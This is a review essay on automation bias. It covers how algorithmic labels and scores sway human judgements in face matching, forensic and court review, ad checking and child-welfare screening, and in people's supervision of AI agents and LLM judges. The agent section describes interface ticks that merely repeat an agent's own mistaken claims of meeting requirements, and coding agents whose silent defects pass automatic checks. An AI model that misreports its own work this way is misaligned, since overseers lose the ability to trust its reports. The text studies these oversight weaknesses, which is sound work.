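In a search, false candidates usually far outnumber true ones. Suppose the detective compares 100 pairs across many cases, and 10 are true matches. Without the algorithm's suggestion, the detective accepts 8 true matches and 18 false ones, so 31% of the acceptances are right. If every pair is labeled "same", the detective accepts about 9 true matches and 33 false ones, and only 22% are right. When the culprit isn't in the database, every extra acceptance is a mistake.

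### When the software is usually right

Researchers can measure influence with labels that are often wrong or no better than chance, but real software is usually much more accurate. Mueller and colleagues used a system that made no errors, which gives a fairer idea of how people use good advice. In one experiment 54 people saw the system's similarity scores, and in another 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". Only one pair in ten showed different people.

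Seeing the software's scores and seeing only its verdict improved people's sensitivity by about the same amount. But people who saw only the verdict were more likely to say "match", so they made more mistakes on pairs showing different people. Their confidence also shifted by about the same amount on every pair. People who saw scores changed their confidence less when the score was close to the software's cutoff for a match, so they were less overconfident on the pairs that were hardest for the software.

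Participants rated each pair before and after seeing the software's answer. Among those who saw only verdicts, even the ratings made beforehand soon shifted towards "match". Repeated "match" verdicts seem to have changed what these participants expected of the next pair.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether the two faces belonged to the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again without another look at the faces. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, and the gain was larger with two seconds of viewing than with ten.

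Participants also became more confident. The share of "definitely" answers rose from 34.2% to 44.4%, and those answers were right 87% of the time, up from 74%, so overall this wasn't confidence inflation. But on the pairs that the system got wrong, its verdict made people less accurate.

People were more likely to switch to the system's answer if they doubted their own. Those who had been guessing switched on 30% of pairs when the system was right and 33% when it was wrong. Those who had answered "definitely" switched on 6.7% of pairs, whether the system was right or wrong. Each participant saw only six of the system's mistakes, too few to show whether time pressure makes people accept more of them.

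### Random scores and criminal records

A detective with a candidate list has to choose among several people rather than judge one pair of faces. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, gave 149 American adults two simulated searches. In each, participants compared a surveillance picture from a real investigation with three faces that facial recognition software had supposedly found. The researchers had actually found the faces through reverse image searches and presumed all three men innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them". Participants rated each face's similarity to the picture from 1 to 7, then picked one man or nobody.

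One search was for an armed robber, and the candidates had randomly assigned "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. The other search was for a robber, and each candidate came with a randomly assigned piece of personal history.

| Information beside the candidate | Average similarity rating | Share of all picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 35% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 32% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 34% |
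| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51% |
| In prison when the crime happened | 3.22 | 26% |
| Served in the US Coast Guard | 3.14 | 23% |

The scores changed people's judgments of how similar the faces were, but not whom they picked. The 110 people who picked someone split almost evenly among the three candidates. The criminal record did affect whom they picked. Of the 84 people who picked someone in that search, 43 chose the man with the record, although his face was no more likely than the others to resemble the culprit's.

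The higher ratings could reflect a face's position as well as its score, a possibility that Stewart and Kukucka don't discuss. The faces appeared in random order, but the first always had a score of 98 and the last always had 84. Real software usually lists the highest score first, so position and score would work together in a police search, but the experiment doesn't show which one matters.

The criminal record may have influenced participants differently. It affected the similarity ratings less than the picks, and the overall test of the ratings narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants were choosing who had committed the crime, and some may have reasoned that a man with similar convictions was more likely to be the robber, even if his face was no better a match. That can be sensible reasoning about guilt, but if the detective then reports a face match and mentions the record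 separately, the record counts twice, like the confession in the fingerprint example.

One reason for caution is that the participants had no training. Another is that no list included the culprit, so the experiment can't separate changes in sensitivity from changes in the criterion. The search with scores also used only White faces, while the search with personal histories used only Black faces. Most participants were White, and people find faces of another race harder to compare. Race could therefore explain why the histories affected picks and the scores did not.

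Many participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-statement check, and the researchers kept everyone in the analysis. This may be why 22 people picked a man who had been in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka think the effects would be stronger in real searches, which return longer lists of more similar faces. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

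They also describe an earlier experiment in which eyewitness evidence influenced investigators. Mock investigators compared four suspects with a computer-made picture of the culprit. They thought the suspect whom two eyewitnesses had supposedly implicated looked most like the picture, although the researchers had chosen that suspect at random. An officer who already knows that a witness picked the suspect may therefore find a weak software match more convincing.

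### Does expertise protect?

A trained examiner should make fewer mistakes than a student but could be just as easy to influence. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2006 study in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had judged before. After learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. In the only study Stewart and Kukucka know of that directly compares experts with novices, biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally.

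The fingerprint experiments are the best evidence on suggestions from software, because the 23 examiners were professionals who thought the cases were real. The results suggest that expertise doesn't remove the influence of a ranking. No novices did the same task, so the results can't show whether expertise reduces that influence.

Some evidence suggests that professional face examiners are more cautious than novices, which may give them an advantage. In the worked example, a cautious examiner might start with a criterion of 0.5 and accept 63% of true matches and 9% of false ones. If a label lowers the criterion to 0, the examiner accepts 80% of true matches and 20% of false ones, so the label more than doubles the number of false matches accepted, even though the examiner's caution keeps that number down.

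Natural ability could matter more than training. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people short videos of a man walking down a corridor, then asked whether a photograph showed the same man. Before asking, they sometimes said that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had or hadn't seen a match. When it was the same man, people were right about 84% of the time after hearing "match" and 76% after hearing "no match". When it was someone else, they were right about 76% and 83% of the time. From these figures, d′, a measure of how well people told the same man from a different one, is about 1.7 with either statement. The criterion, which is lower when people are more willing to say "same man", is 0.14 after "no match" and −0.14 after "match".

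Participants were also slightly more confident when the statement was true than when it was false. People who scored higher on a standard face memory test were influenced as much as anyone else, but this is weak evidence that ability offers no protection, because only one participant scored as highly as a super-recogniser. The test scores also didn't predict overall accuracy on the videos, so the test may not have measured the ability the task needed.

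Two other findings suggest that ability helps people use good advice. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), the people who did best with a simulated system tended to be already good at matching faces. Mueller and colleagues found that people who were more accurate alone gained a larger share of the improvement available to them. But their system made no mistakes, so their experiment can't show whether the same people would have rejected a wrong answer.

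The difficulty of a comparison probably matters as much as the examiner's skill. According to Stewart and Kukucka, outside information influences fingerprint examiners more when the prints are hard to compare. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022) reports a similar pattern for faces partly hidden by masks. An expert may easily reject a wrong suggestion about two clear photographs, but police often have a dark or blurred picture, and then even an expert has to guess.

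Many people who run face recognition searches for police aren't experts. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government report that found only 5% of FBI agents using face recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven federal agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches.

Telling investigators to disregard the software can't be relied on to replace training. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes the Italian police system, which returns 50 candidates with a similarity percentage for each. Officers are sometimes told to disregard the percentages. This may be hard to do, since the students who tried to ignore simple labels failed.

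### Can AI correct a human bias?

An algorithm's suggestion can also improve a judgement. People think a very confident witness is less likely to be right if the witness explains a choice by mentioning a feature, as in "I remember his eyes", than if the witness says "I remember him". In *Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?*, Kelso, Grabman and colleagues (2024) call this the featural justification effect.

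In the study, 1,010 people read witnesses' statements and judged how likely each identification was to be accurate. Some had no help, while others saw an AI's estimate alone, with a graphical explanation, or in a format meant to make them think harder before accepting it. The AI's help removed the bias only among people who found the AI very useful. The bias remained strong among those who distrusted it.

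The experiment doesn't show that police should persuade officers to trust such a tool, because the researchers didn't decide at random who would find the AI useful. People may have followed it because they found it useful, but they may also have found it useful because it agreed with them.

All the identifications were also correct and made with high confidence, so giving the witness more credit was always an improvement. Kelso (2024), in *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?*, reports a second experiment that included mistaken identifications. In that experiment, the AI made people better at telling correct identifications from mistaken ones when the witness mentioned a feature or said they recognised the person, but it made no difference when the witness said only that the person seemed familiar.

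This is a gain in sensitivity, which the labels on faces never produced. But the AI's estimates came from laboratory witnesses, and Kelso and colleagues don't yet recommend that police adopt the AI.

### Police reports and interviews

None of these experiments tested officers editing AI-drafted police reports or chatbots interviewing witnesses. Research on those two uses needs a separate review, because officers would be checking the AI's words against their own memory, and witnesses would be first recording their memories with the AI's help.

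An officer editing a draft has to compare it with their memory of the incident. A wrong sentence could get mixed into that memory, much as a mugshot can get mixed into a witness's memory of a crime. A missing detail may be harder to catch, because nothing on the page prompts the officer to look for it.

With an AI interviewer, the risk comes earlier, when the witness is questioned. Someone else can compare two photographs again without the algorithm's label, but nobody can go back to a witness's original memory if a chatbot's leading question has changed it. A good experiment on either tool would therefore have to test what people remember of the event afterwards, as well as whether the finished text is accurate.

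## How does an AI's verdict affect reviewers' decisions and confidence?

Many people who check AI outputs work on material such as adverts, court filings, tables of figures and computer code, rather than faces and fingerprints. At Anoki, which turns catalogue pages into video ads, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes when they could see the AI's findings, while the two who worked without them averaged 26%.

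### Were the extra marks right?

The findings influenced what people marked. The one person who reviewed the ads both ways marked 57% of the scenes with the findings and 19% without them two weeks later. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that remembering the findings should have narrowed this gap. Reviews took longer with the findings (a median of 4.1 minutes, versus 2.9 without), but time doesn't fully explain the difference. When unaided reviewers spent at least 4.1 minutes on an ad, they marked 35% of the scenes, while the aided majority had marked 65% in the same ads.

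It is much harder to say how much of this influence was error, because the AI may have been pointing at real defects. Some rough arithmetic shows how wide the range is. On 120 scenes from other ads, which people had labelled before the AI reviewed them, the AI flagged 26 of the 29 scenes with a product defect (90%) and 30 of the 91 clean ones (33%). In the main round it flagged 70% of all scenes. If it was equally accurate there, the share of defective scenes, p, has to satisfy

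0.90p + 0.33(1 − p) = 0.70

which makes p about 0.65. The aided reviewers would then have marked roughly the right number of scenes, and the unaided ones would have missed most of the defects.

If defects were no more common in the main round than on the labelled scenes, where 24% had one, the AI would have flagged nearly two-thirds of the clean scenes. The unaided reviewers would have marked about the right number of scenes, and more than half of the aided reviewers' marks would have been wrong. The truth probably lies between this result and that of the first calculation. The labelled set left out 26 scenes on which the labellers disagreed, so the AI's error rates on ordinary scenes are likely to be higher than the first calculation assumes.

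The study also had few reviewers. Only two worked without the findings. One marked 19% of scenes and their average was 26%, so the other must have marked about 33%. A different pair could have produced a noticeably larger or smaller gap.

Reviewers' marks are harder to interpret because the software copies an AI finding into the reviewer's answer with one click. A mark may mean that the reviewer studied the scene and saw the defect, or only that they clicked to accept the AI's finding. Marking a defect that the AI hasn't flagged takes more work, since the reviewer has to answer that the product is wrong and then pick out the scenes. When reviewers accepted a product finding, they kept the AI's category for the fault 91% of the time.

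However, the reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 lines that the AI flagged for mispronunciation. Among the product findings, they accepted 90% of those about garbled text and 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings. Garbled text is easy to see once someone points to it, so the findings probably helped partly by directing the reviewers' attention.

### Recommendations that come with their evidence

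Court cases are a better test of whether AI advice improves decisions, because lawyers can work out the right answers separately. A default judgment is a ruling for the person who sued, made because the other side never responded. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases, so usually nobody is in court to point out mistakes. Staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% should have failed outright and 10% should have led to a smaller award.

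The researchers, most of them at Stanford, then built an AI assistant and tested it with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. A random group saw the AI's recommendation on each requirement, and the rest worked alone. The AI's recommendations raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut the time per requirement by 26%.

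| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students told defective cases from valid ones better with the AI, beyond any change in how readily they rejected cases. For defects that the creditor could fix by amending the complaint, students working alone caught 86% and wrongly rejected 31% of valid cases. With the AI, they caught 89% and wrongly rejected 18%, which raised their sensitivity (d′) from about 1.6 to 2.1. The labels in the face-matching experiments did not raise sensitivity, but many of those labels were wrong or random, whereas this AI was more accurate than the students. Students with the AI did about as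 well as the AI alone, so much of the gain may have come from just following it.

The assistant's citations gave students a quick way to check its recommendation before following it. The software first retrieves the pages most likely to matter, and a language model picks out quotations and tables from them. The software then searches the original filing for each passage and discards any it can't find. The model then writes its recommendation, with a link to each remaining passage. A student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 sees the sentence the date came from and can open the page.

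The case files average 55 pages, so checking a quoted date is much faster than finding one. Reviewers saved about 30% or more of their time on most of the requirements that involve searching many pages for a fact. They saved only 18% on the chain of title (the record of who has owned the debt), which takes more reasoning.

Even when a quotation is genuine, the AI may have missed a conflicting figure twenty pages later. The trial also had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the citations. Some over-reliance remained. Students with the AI caught most of its mistakes, but when it was wrong, they tended to do slightly worse than students who had never seen its answer. Worledge and colleagues add that real court staff have more experience and less time than the students, and either difference could change the result.

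### Which reviewers miss the AI's mistakes?

The students in the court trial all filled in the same form, and nobody asked about their attitudes toward AI. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on both task design and attitudes toward AI, with 2,784 participants. They saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures.

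The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, while others could just say it was wrong. The first three figures were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the participants heard that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with an incorrect figure.

Requiring people to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's made them reject fewer. They missed more of its errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy didn't fall. It was 68% with the extra work and 66% without, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for participants' age, sex and other characteristics. Beck and colleagues think people were saving themselves effort. That may be right, but people who have to supply a better figure may also wait until they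 have found one before rejecting the AI's, which is a good habit if false corrections do serious harm. A company that mainly worries about missed errors should still avoid making it more work to disagree with the AI than to agree.

Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three figures made a meaningful difference, but people's attitudes to AI did seem to matter. Those who had expressed more favourable views in a survey a week earlier missed more errors, while sceptics wrongly rejected more figures but were more accurate overall.

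These findings don't show that companies should hire sceptics. Only 44% of the participants had taken the survey, and people who dislike AI may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. The AI was also wrong on four of the seven scored tables, and doubting an AI helps when it is wrong that often. If it were wrong once in twenty times, the same doubts would mostly lead people to reject correct figures.

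Participants caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of the figures with a typing mistake and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were on the screen. A reviewer who doesn't understand the rules may look carefully and still have no reason to disagree with the AI.

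### When people overrule a wrong score

People don't always follow a score, even when overruling it takes effort. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. Staff decided whether to investigate, but the highest-risk calls were labeled "mandatory" on the screen, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered that a fault had put some wrong information into the scores.

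De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others.

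The staff had good evidence of their own. They heard the call, could look up the family's records in the county's database, and had learned to do the job before the tool arrived. The fault had often turned information about a family into a zero in the tool's calculation, but the staff could still see the correct entry in the database. An officer comparing a blurred picture with a face from a search usually can't see evidence that is unaffected by the search's error.

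These results come from old records rather than an experiment, and the recalculated risk score is more accurate but still an estimate. Staff investigated more than half of the calls with a mistaken label, compared with about 45% of calls overall. Some of those families probably did need a visit, so we can't tell from the records how many investigations the label caused. Still, De-Arteaga and colleagues show that a wrong score doesn't have to determine what experienced people decide.

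Judges often overrule risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on tools that predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, with no sign of over-reliance. In the first randomised trial in a real court, judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates were no different from those of judges who didn't see them. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence weakened over time.

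Overruling a score helps only if the judge has a good reason. The review describes an analysis of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. The better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will reoffend or miss court.

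The court research may not apply to reviewers who check today's AI models. Most of the tools used in court are simple formulas with limited accuracy. Pretrial tools typically score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a judge has good reason to give them little weight. Judges also consider things other than risk, such as what punishment a crime deserves, so they may accept a prediction but reject the recommendation. An average effect near zero could also result from a few judges relying too much on the score while others ignore it.

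### The cost of disagreeing

A recommendation can change a decision without changing what the reviewer believes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, describe a judge who thinks a defendant is probably safe to release but fears the consequences of being wrong after the algorithm has recommended jail. In their mathematical model of this situation, a mistake is worse for the decision-maker if it went against the recommendation.

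The model also fits the suitcase reviewer. Suppose a false alarm costs the company 1 unit and a missed defect costs it 3. The reviewer should mark a defect whenever its probability is higher than

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%

Now suppose that missing a defect is 2 units worse for the reviewer if the AI flagged it, because a manager will ask why they ignored the flag. The threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. A reviewer who thinks a defect is 20% likely after taking the flag into account will mark one, although the company would be better off if they didn't.

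The same thing can happen when the AI finds nothing wrong. If contradicting the AI adds 2 units to the reviewer's penalty for a false alarm, the threshold rises to (1 + 2) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3), or 50%. A reviewer who thinks a defect is 40% likely will then let the output through. Whether or not the AI reports a defect, the reviewer's own view of the evidence has less effect on the decision than it should.

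McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation, especially when it is least certain. The reviewer loses a little information but has no recommendation to go against, and so decides on the evidence. If ignoring one kind of recommendation carries a particularly high penalty, the algorithm should also make that recommendation less often. Both proposals come from a mathematical model, not an experiment, and the model assumes that people know exactly how reliable the algorithm is.

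The model explains why better information about an AI's accuracy may not be enough. Reviewers who learn that half of the flags are wrong can correct their beliefs, but they still answer to a manager who blames them for missing a defect only if the AI had flagged it. The manager could remove that pressure by treating every missed defect alike.

### Confidence moves towards the AI's

An AI can also affect how sure people feel. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 270 people details such as age, education and occupation and asked them to guess whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone, rating their confidence in every answer. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's answer and its confidence. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence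 also averaged 80%.

The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gap shrank while people worked with the AI, and after the AI was gone it was still smaller than at the start. The AI's role made no detectable difference, whether it was an adviser, an equal partner or the one making the decision while the person watched.

Participants' own answers were right about 64% of the time, and this didn't change significantly between stages. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its 80% confidence meant becoming more overconfident. In the first stage, more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17, but in the later stages the correlation was close to zero.

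Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's, and by the last stage the gap between the two was no longer significantly smaller than at the start. This makes sense, because repeatedly learning that they are wrong a third of the time gives people a reason to feel less than 80% sure.

The experiment's design makes the AI's influence less certain, because every participant worked with the AI and its average confidence was always the same. Most people started below the AI's average of 80%, so if practice alone made them surer, they would also have moved closer to the AI. Some who started above 80% did come down, which practice wouldn't explain, but unusually high ratings often fall when researchers measure them again. A stronger test would give some people an AI that is 60% confident, others one that is 95% confident,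 and a third group no AI at all.

Li and colleagues' results resemble the finding that witnesses become surer after an officer says "Good, you identified the suspect", but the two kinds of experiment measure different things. The officer comments on a choice the witness has already made, and the researchers then ask how sure the witness was at the time. Li and colleagues asked new questions each time, so their results concern confidence that carries over from one judgement to the next, not a changed memory of an earlier one.

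"Feedback" also means nearly opposite things in these two cases. The officer's remark misleads mistaken witnesses, whereas participants in the income experiment received true information about their mistakes, and this limited the AI's influence. A company gives its reviewers more useful feedback by telling them how often they turn out to be right than by telling them how often they agree with the AI, which is something like the officer's remark.

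One group in the income experiment, for whom the AI acted as an adviser, was in a situation closer to the witnesses'. These participants saw the AI's answer after giving their own, then made a final decision and rated their confidence again. Their average confidence was within 8 points of the AI's for their first answers, on average, and within 3 points for their final decisions. But they could also change their answers after seeing the AI's, and the researchers didn't ask how carefully they had looked at the details. To find out whether an AI's agreement distorts reviewers' memories, as an officer's approval distorts witnesses', researchers would need to ask that question after reviewers had made a final choice.

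### Supervising agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites or writing and testing a program. The person supervising it often sees only the finished result and a long record of what it did. Reading the whole record can take longer than doing the task, so designers try to summarise it.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that lists a task's requirements, marks each as met, unknown or contradicted, and links it to the relevant step. They compared it with the ordinary record of steps and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both to judge whether answers that an agent had found on the web were correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

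Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new interface, too small a difference to mean much. Average confidence rose from 4.2 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. It rose most, from 3.6 to 4.8, when participants accepted a wrong answer. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the agent's 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new interface.

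The green ticks probably contributed to this. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a tick that looked like the result of a check but only repeated the agent's conclusion. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the study had only twelve participants, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that it had little statistical power. People who spotted an error were faster with the interface, taking about 230 seconds compared with 271 without it.

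In a study of programmers, performance improved but confidence barely changed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier programs performed. Their average confidence on these tasks was 4.2 out of 5 in the first round and 4.1 in the second.

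It is unclear whether participants improved because of the results they saw or because of practice, since nobody did the second round without seeing the results. Confidence was a poor guide to who had found the defect. When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases.

The programmers couldn't finish a task until the program passed the automatic checks, and they rated their confidence only after that, unlike a witness whose confidence an officer records at once. A pass is somewhat like an approving remark to a witness, because it suggests that the program is right without showing that it meets every requirement. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't collect ratings before the checks, so it isn't clear how much the pass raised the programmers' confidence.

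Professionals also read too much into passing tests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. One shortcut the developers described was treating test results as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. This saves a lot of reading and is reasonable if the tests are thorough, but it misses the kind of defect that passed the checks in the programming study.

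What the programmers did was a better sign of whether they had fixed a silent defect than how confident they felt. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. When they rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, they gave themselves an average of almost one point more, out of five, on the task they got right.

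Seeing the checks fail seemed to make participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after one where the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks.

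## How much does a reviewer's agreement with an AI prove?

How much a reviewer's confirmation adds to the evidence for an AI's flag depends on how often the reviewer confirms correct flags and how often they confirm incorrect ones.

Forensic experts often use a likelihood ratio to solve a similar problem, explaining what a DNA match proves. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines this ratio as the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the hypothesis is false. As in the calculation for confident witnesses, multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

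Suppose 10% of a company's items have a defect, and its AI flags 90% of the defective items and 20% of the clean ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5. The odds that an item is defective are 1 to 9 before the flag and 4.5 to 9 after it, so 33% of flagged items are defective.

A reviewer who never sees the flags marks 80% of defective items and 10% of clean ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If the two findings are independent once the truth is given, the company can multiply the ratios:

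1/9 × 4.5 × 8 = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1, so an item that both the AI and the reviewer mark is defective 80% of the time.

"Independent once the truth is given" means that the reviewer is equally likely to mark a defective item whether or not the AI flagged it, and that the same is true of clean items. The reviewer and the AI will still agree more often than chance, because both respond to real defects. The condition only rules out agreement for other reasons, such as the reviewer having seen the AI's flag.

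Now suppose that a different reviewer does see the flags, and agrees with 95% of those on defective items and 60% of those on clean ones. This reviewer's agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, and raises the probability of a defect from 33% to 44%. For 2,000 items, the numbers are:

| | Defective | Clean | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
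| Items the AI flags | 180 | 360 | 33% |
| Flags the independent reviewer confirms | 144 | 36 | 80% |
| Flags the reviewer who saw them confirms | 171 | 216 | 44% |

### Counting the flag twice

A manager could easily mistake the second reviewer for the first. The company might test its reviewers without the AI, find that they mark 80% of defective items and 10% of clean ones, and then start showing them the AI's flags. If the manager keeps using the likelihood ratio of 8 from that test, they will expect about 77 of the 387 confirmed items to be clean, when 216 actually are.

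The manager has counted the flag twice, as a jury can count a confession twice. In ASIS's *Confessions Corrupting Witnesses* (2009), the researcher Hasel discusses a case in which a witness came forward only because of a confession, and argues that a jury should treat the two as one piece of evidence. Treating the flag and the agreement of a reviewer who saw it as one piece of evidence would go slightly too far, because the reviewer still rejects more wrong flags than right ones. Their agreement is some evidence, but much weaker than a second independent finding.

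*Confessions That Corrupt* looked for this problem in the records of people exonerated by DNA evidence. Cases with a false confession were significantly more likely to contain several kinds of bad evidence than cases with a mistaken eyewitness. Invalid or improper forensic science accompanied the false confessions most often, followed by mistaken identifications. This fits the idea that confessions influence other evidence, although police who extract a false confession may also be careless elsewhere in the investigation. Kassin and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping confessions from witnesses and forensic examiners so that their judgements stay independent.

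The harm also depends on what the person reading the file knows. Gebharter (2026), who examines which information experts should use, distinguishes a fact-finder who reasons about how the evidence came about from one who doesn't know its causes. A manager can use 1.6 instead of 8 only if they know that the reviewer saw the flag, and a file marked only "confirmed by reviewer" doesn't include that information.

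### When people grade an AI judge

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade other models' work, then compare its rulings with people's. If those people have seen the judge's rulings, their agreement overstates its accuracy. In the example above, only 33% of the AI's flags are right, but the reviewer who sees them agrees with 72% (387 of 540). The independent reviewer agrees with 33%, which matches the AI's accuracy only by coincidence, because this reviewer rejects as many correct flags as they accept incorrect ones.

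Some researchers still check judges this way. For *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of small AI models that inspect images for anomalies, five experts checked a judge's grades on 370 questions. They saw the correct answer, the model's answer, and the judge's score and explanation, then marked whether they agreed with the score. The researchers considered blind scoring but chose this method because it demanded less of the experts' attention. To limit anchoring, they chose experts who had not helped to prepare the questions. Seeing the judge's score could still have influenced the experts, though having the correct answer should have helped them resist it.

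*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) used a better design. One person labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's label or reasoning, or the name of the model that produced each claim.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement before and after reviewers saw a judge's rulings. In this benchmark, an AI agent works a simulated day in an office, and the judge decides whether it passed each check on a list, such as not promising an advertiser a slot before the sales manager has approved it. Ten people reviewed 1,909 of the rulings, usually with two people on each. They first decided whether the agent had passed without seeing the judge's ruling, then answered again after seeing it, and a final time after discussing it with each other.

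| | Reviewer agrees with judge | Two reviewers agree | Rulings both reviewers reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the ruling | 93.1% | 90.4% | 20 |
| After seeing it | 96.3% | 94.0% | 6 |
| After discussion | 97.2% | 98.7% | 20 |

In the blind stage, before the reviewers saw the judge's rulings, the judge matched a reviewer more often than a second reviewer did, so this result can't come from reviewers following the judge. But after they saw the rulings, the number of rulings that both rejected fell from 20 to 6. Measured only at that stage, the judge would have appeared wrong on 0.7% of the rulings on which the reviewers agreed, compared with 2.4% in the blind stage.

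Some reviewers may have changed their answers because the judge noticed something they had missed. But after discussion, the number of jointly rejected rulings rose back to 20. If these were mostly the same rulings, the reviewers had been right the first time and had briefly given way to the judge.

Barres and colleagues also compared verdicts on whole runs (an agent's full working day), which pass only if every check passes. After discussion, the judge matched the reviewers on 94.7% of 150 runs. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers had by then seen the judge's rulings, "which can only have drawn their answers toward it". In all eight disagreements, the judge had passed a run that the reviewers failed. Those eight runs are 11% of the 73 the judge passed, and the true share could be higher because the reviewers' answers may have moved towards the judge's.

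Even blind agreement can make a judge look more accurate than it is when most answers are the same. Reviewers failed the agent on only about 14% of checks, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them about 86% of the time. The benchmark's main judge had passed the agent on 29.5% of the checks where a blind reviewer failed it.

### Labels that contain the model's own answers

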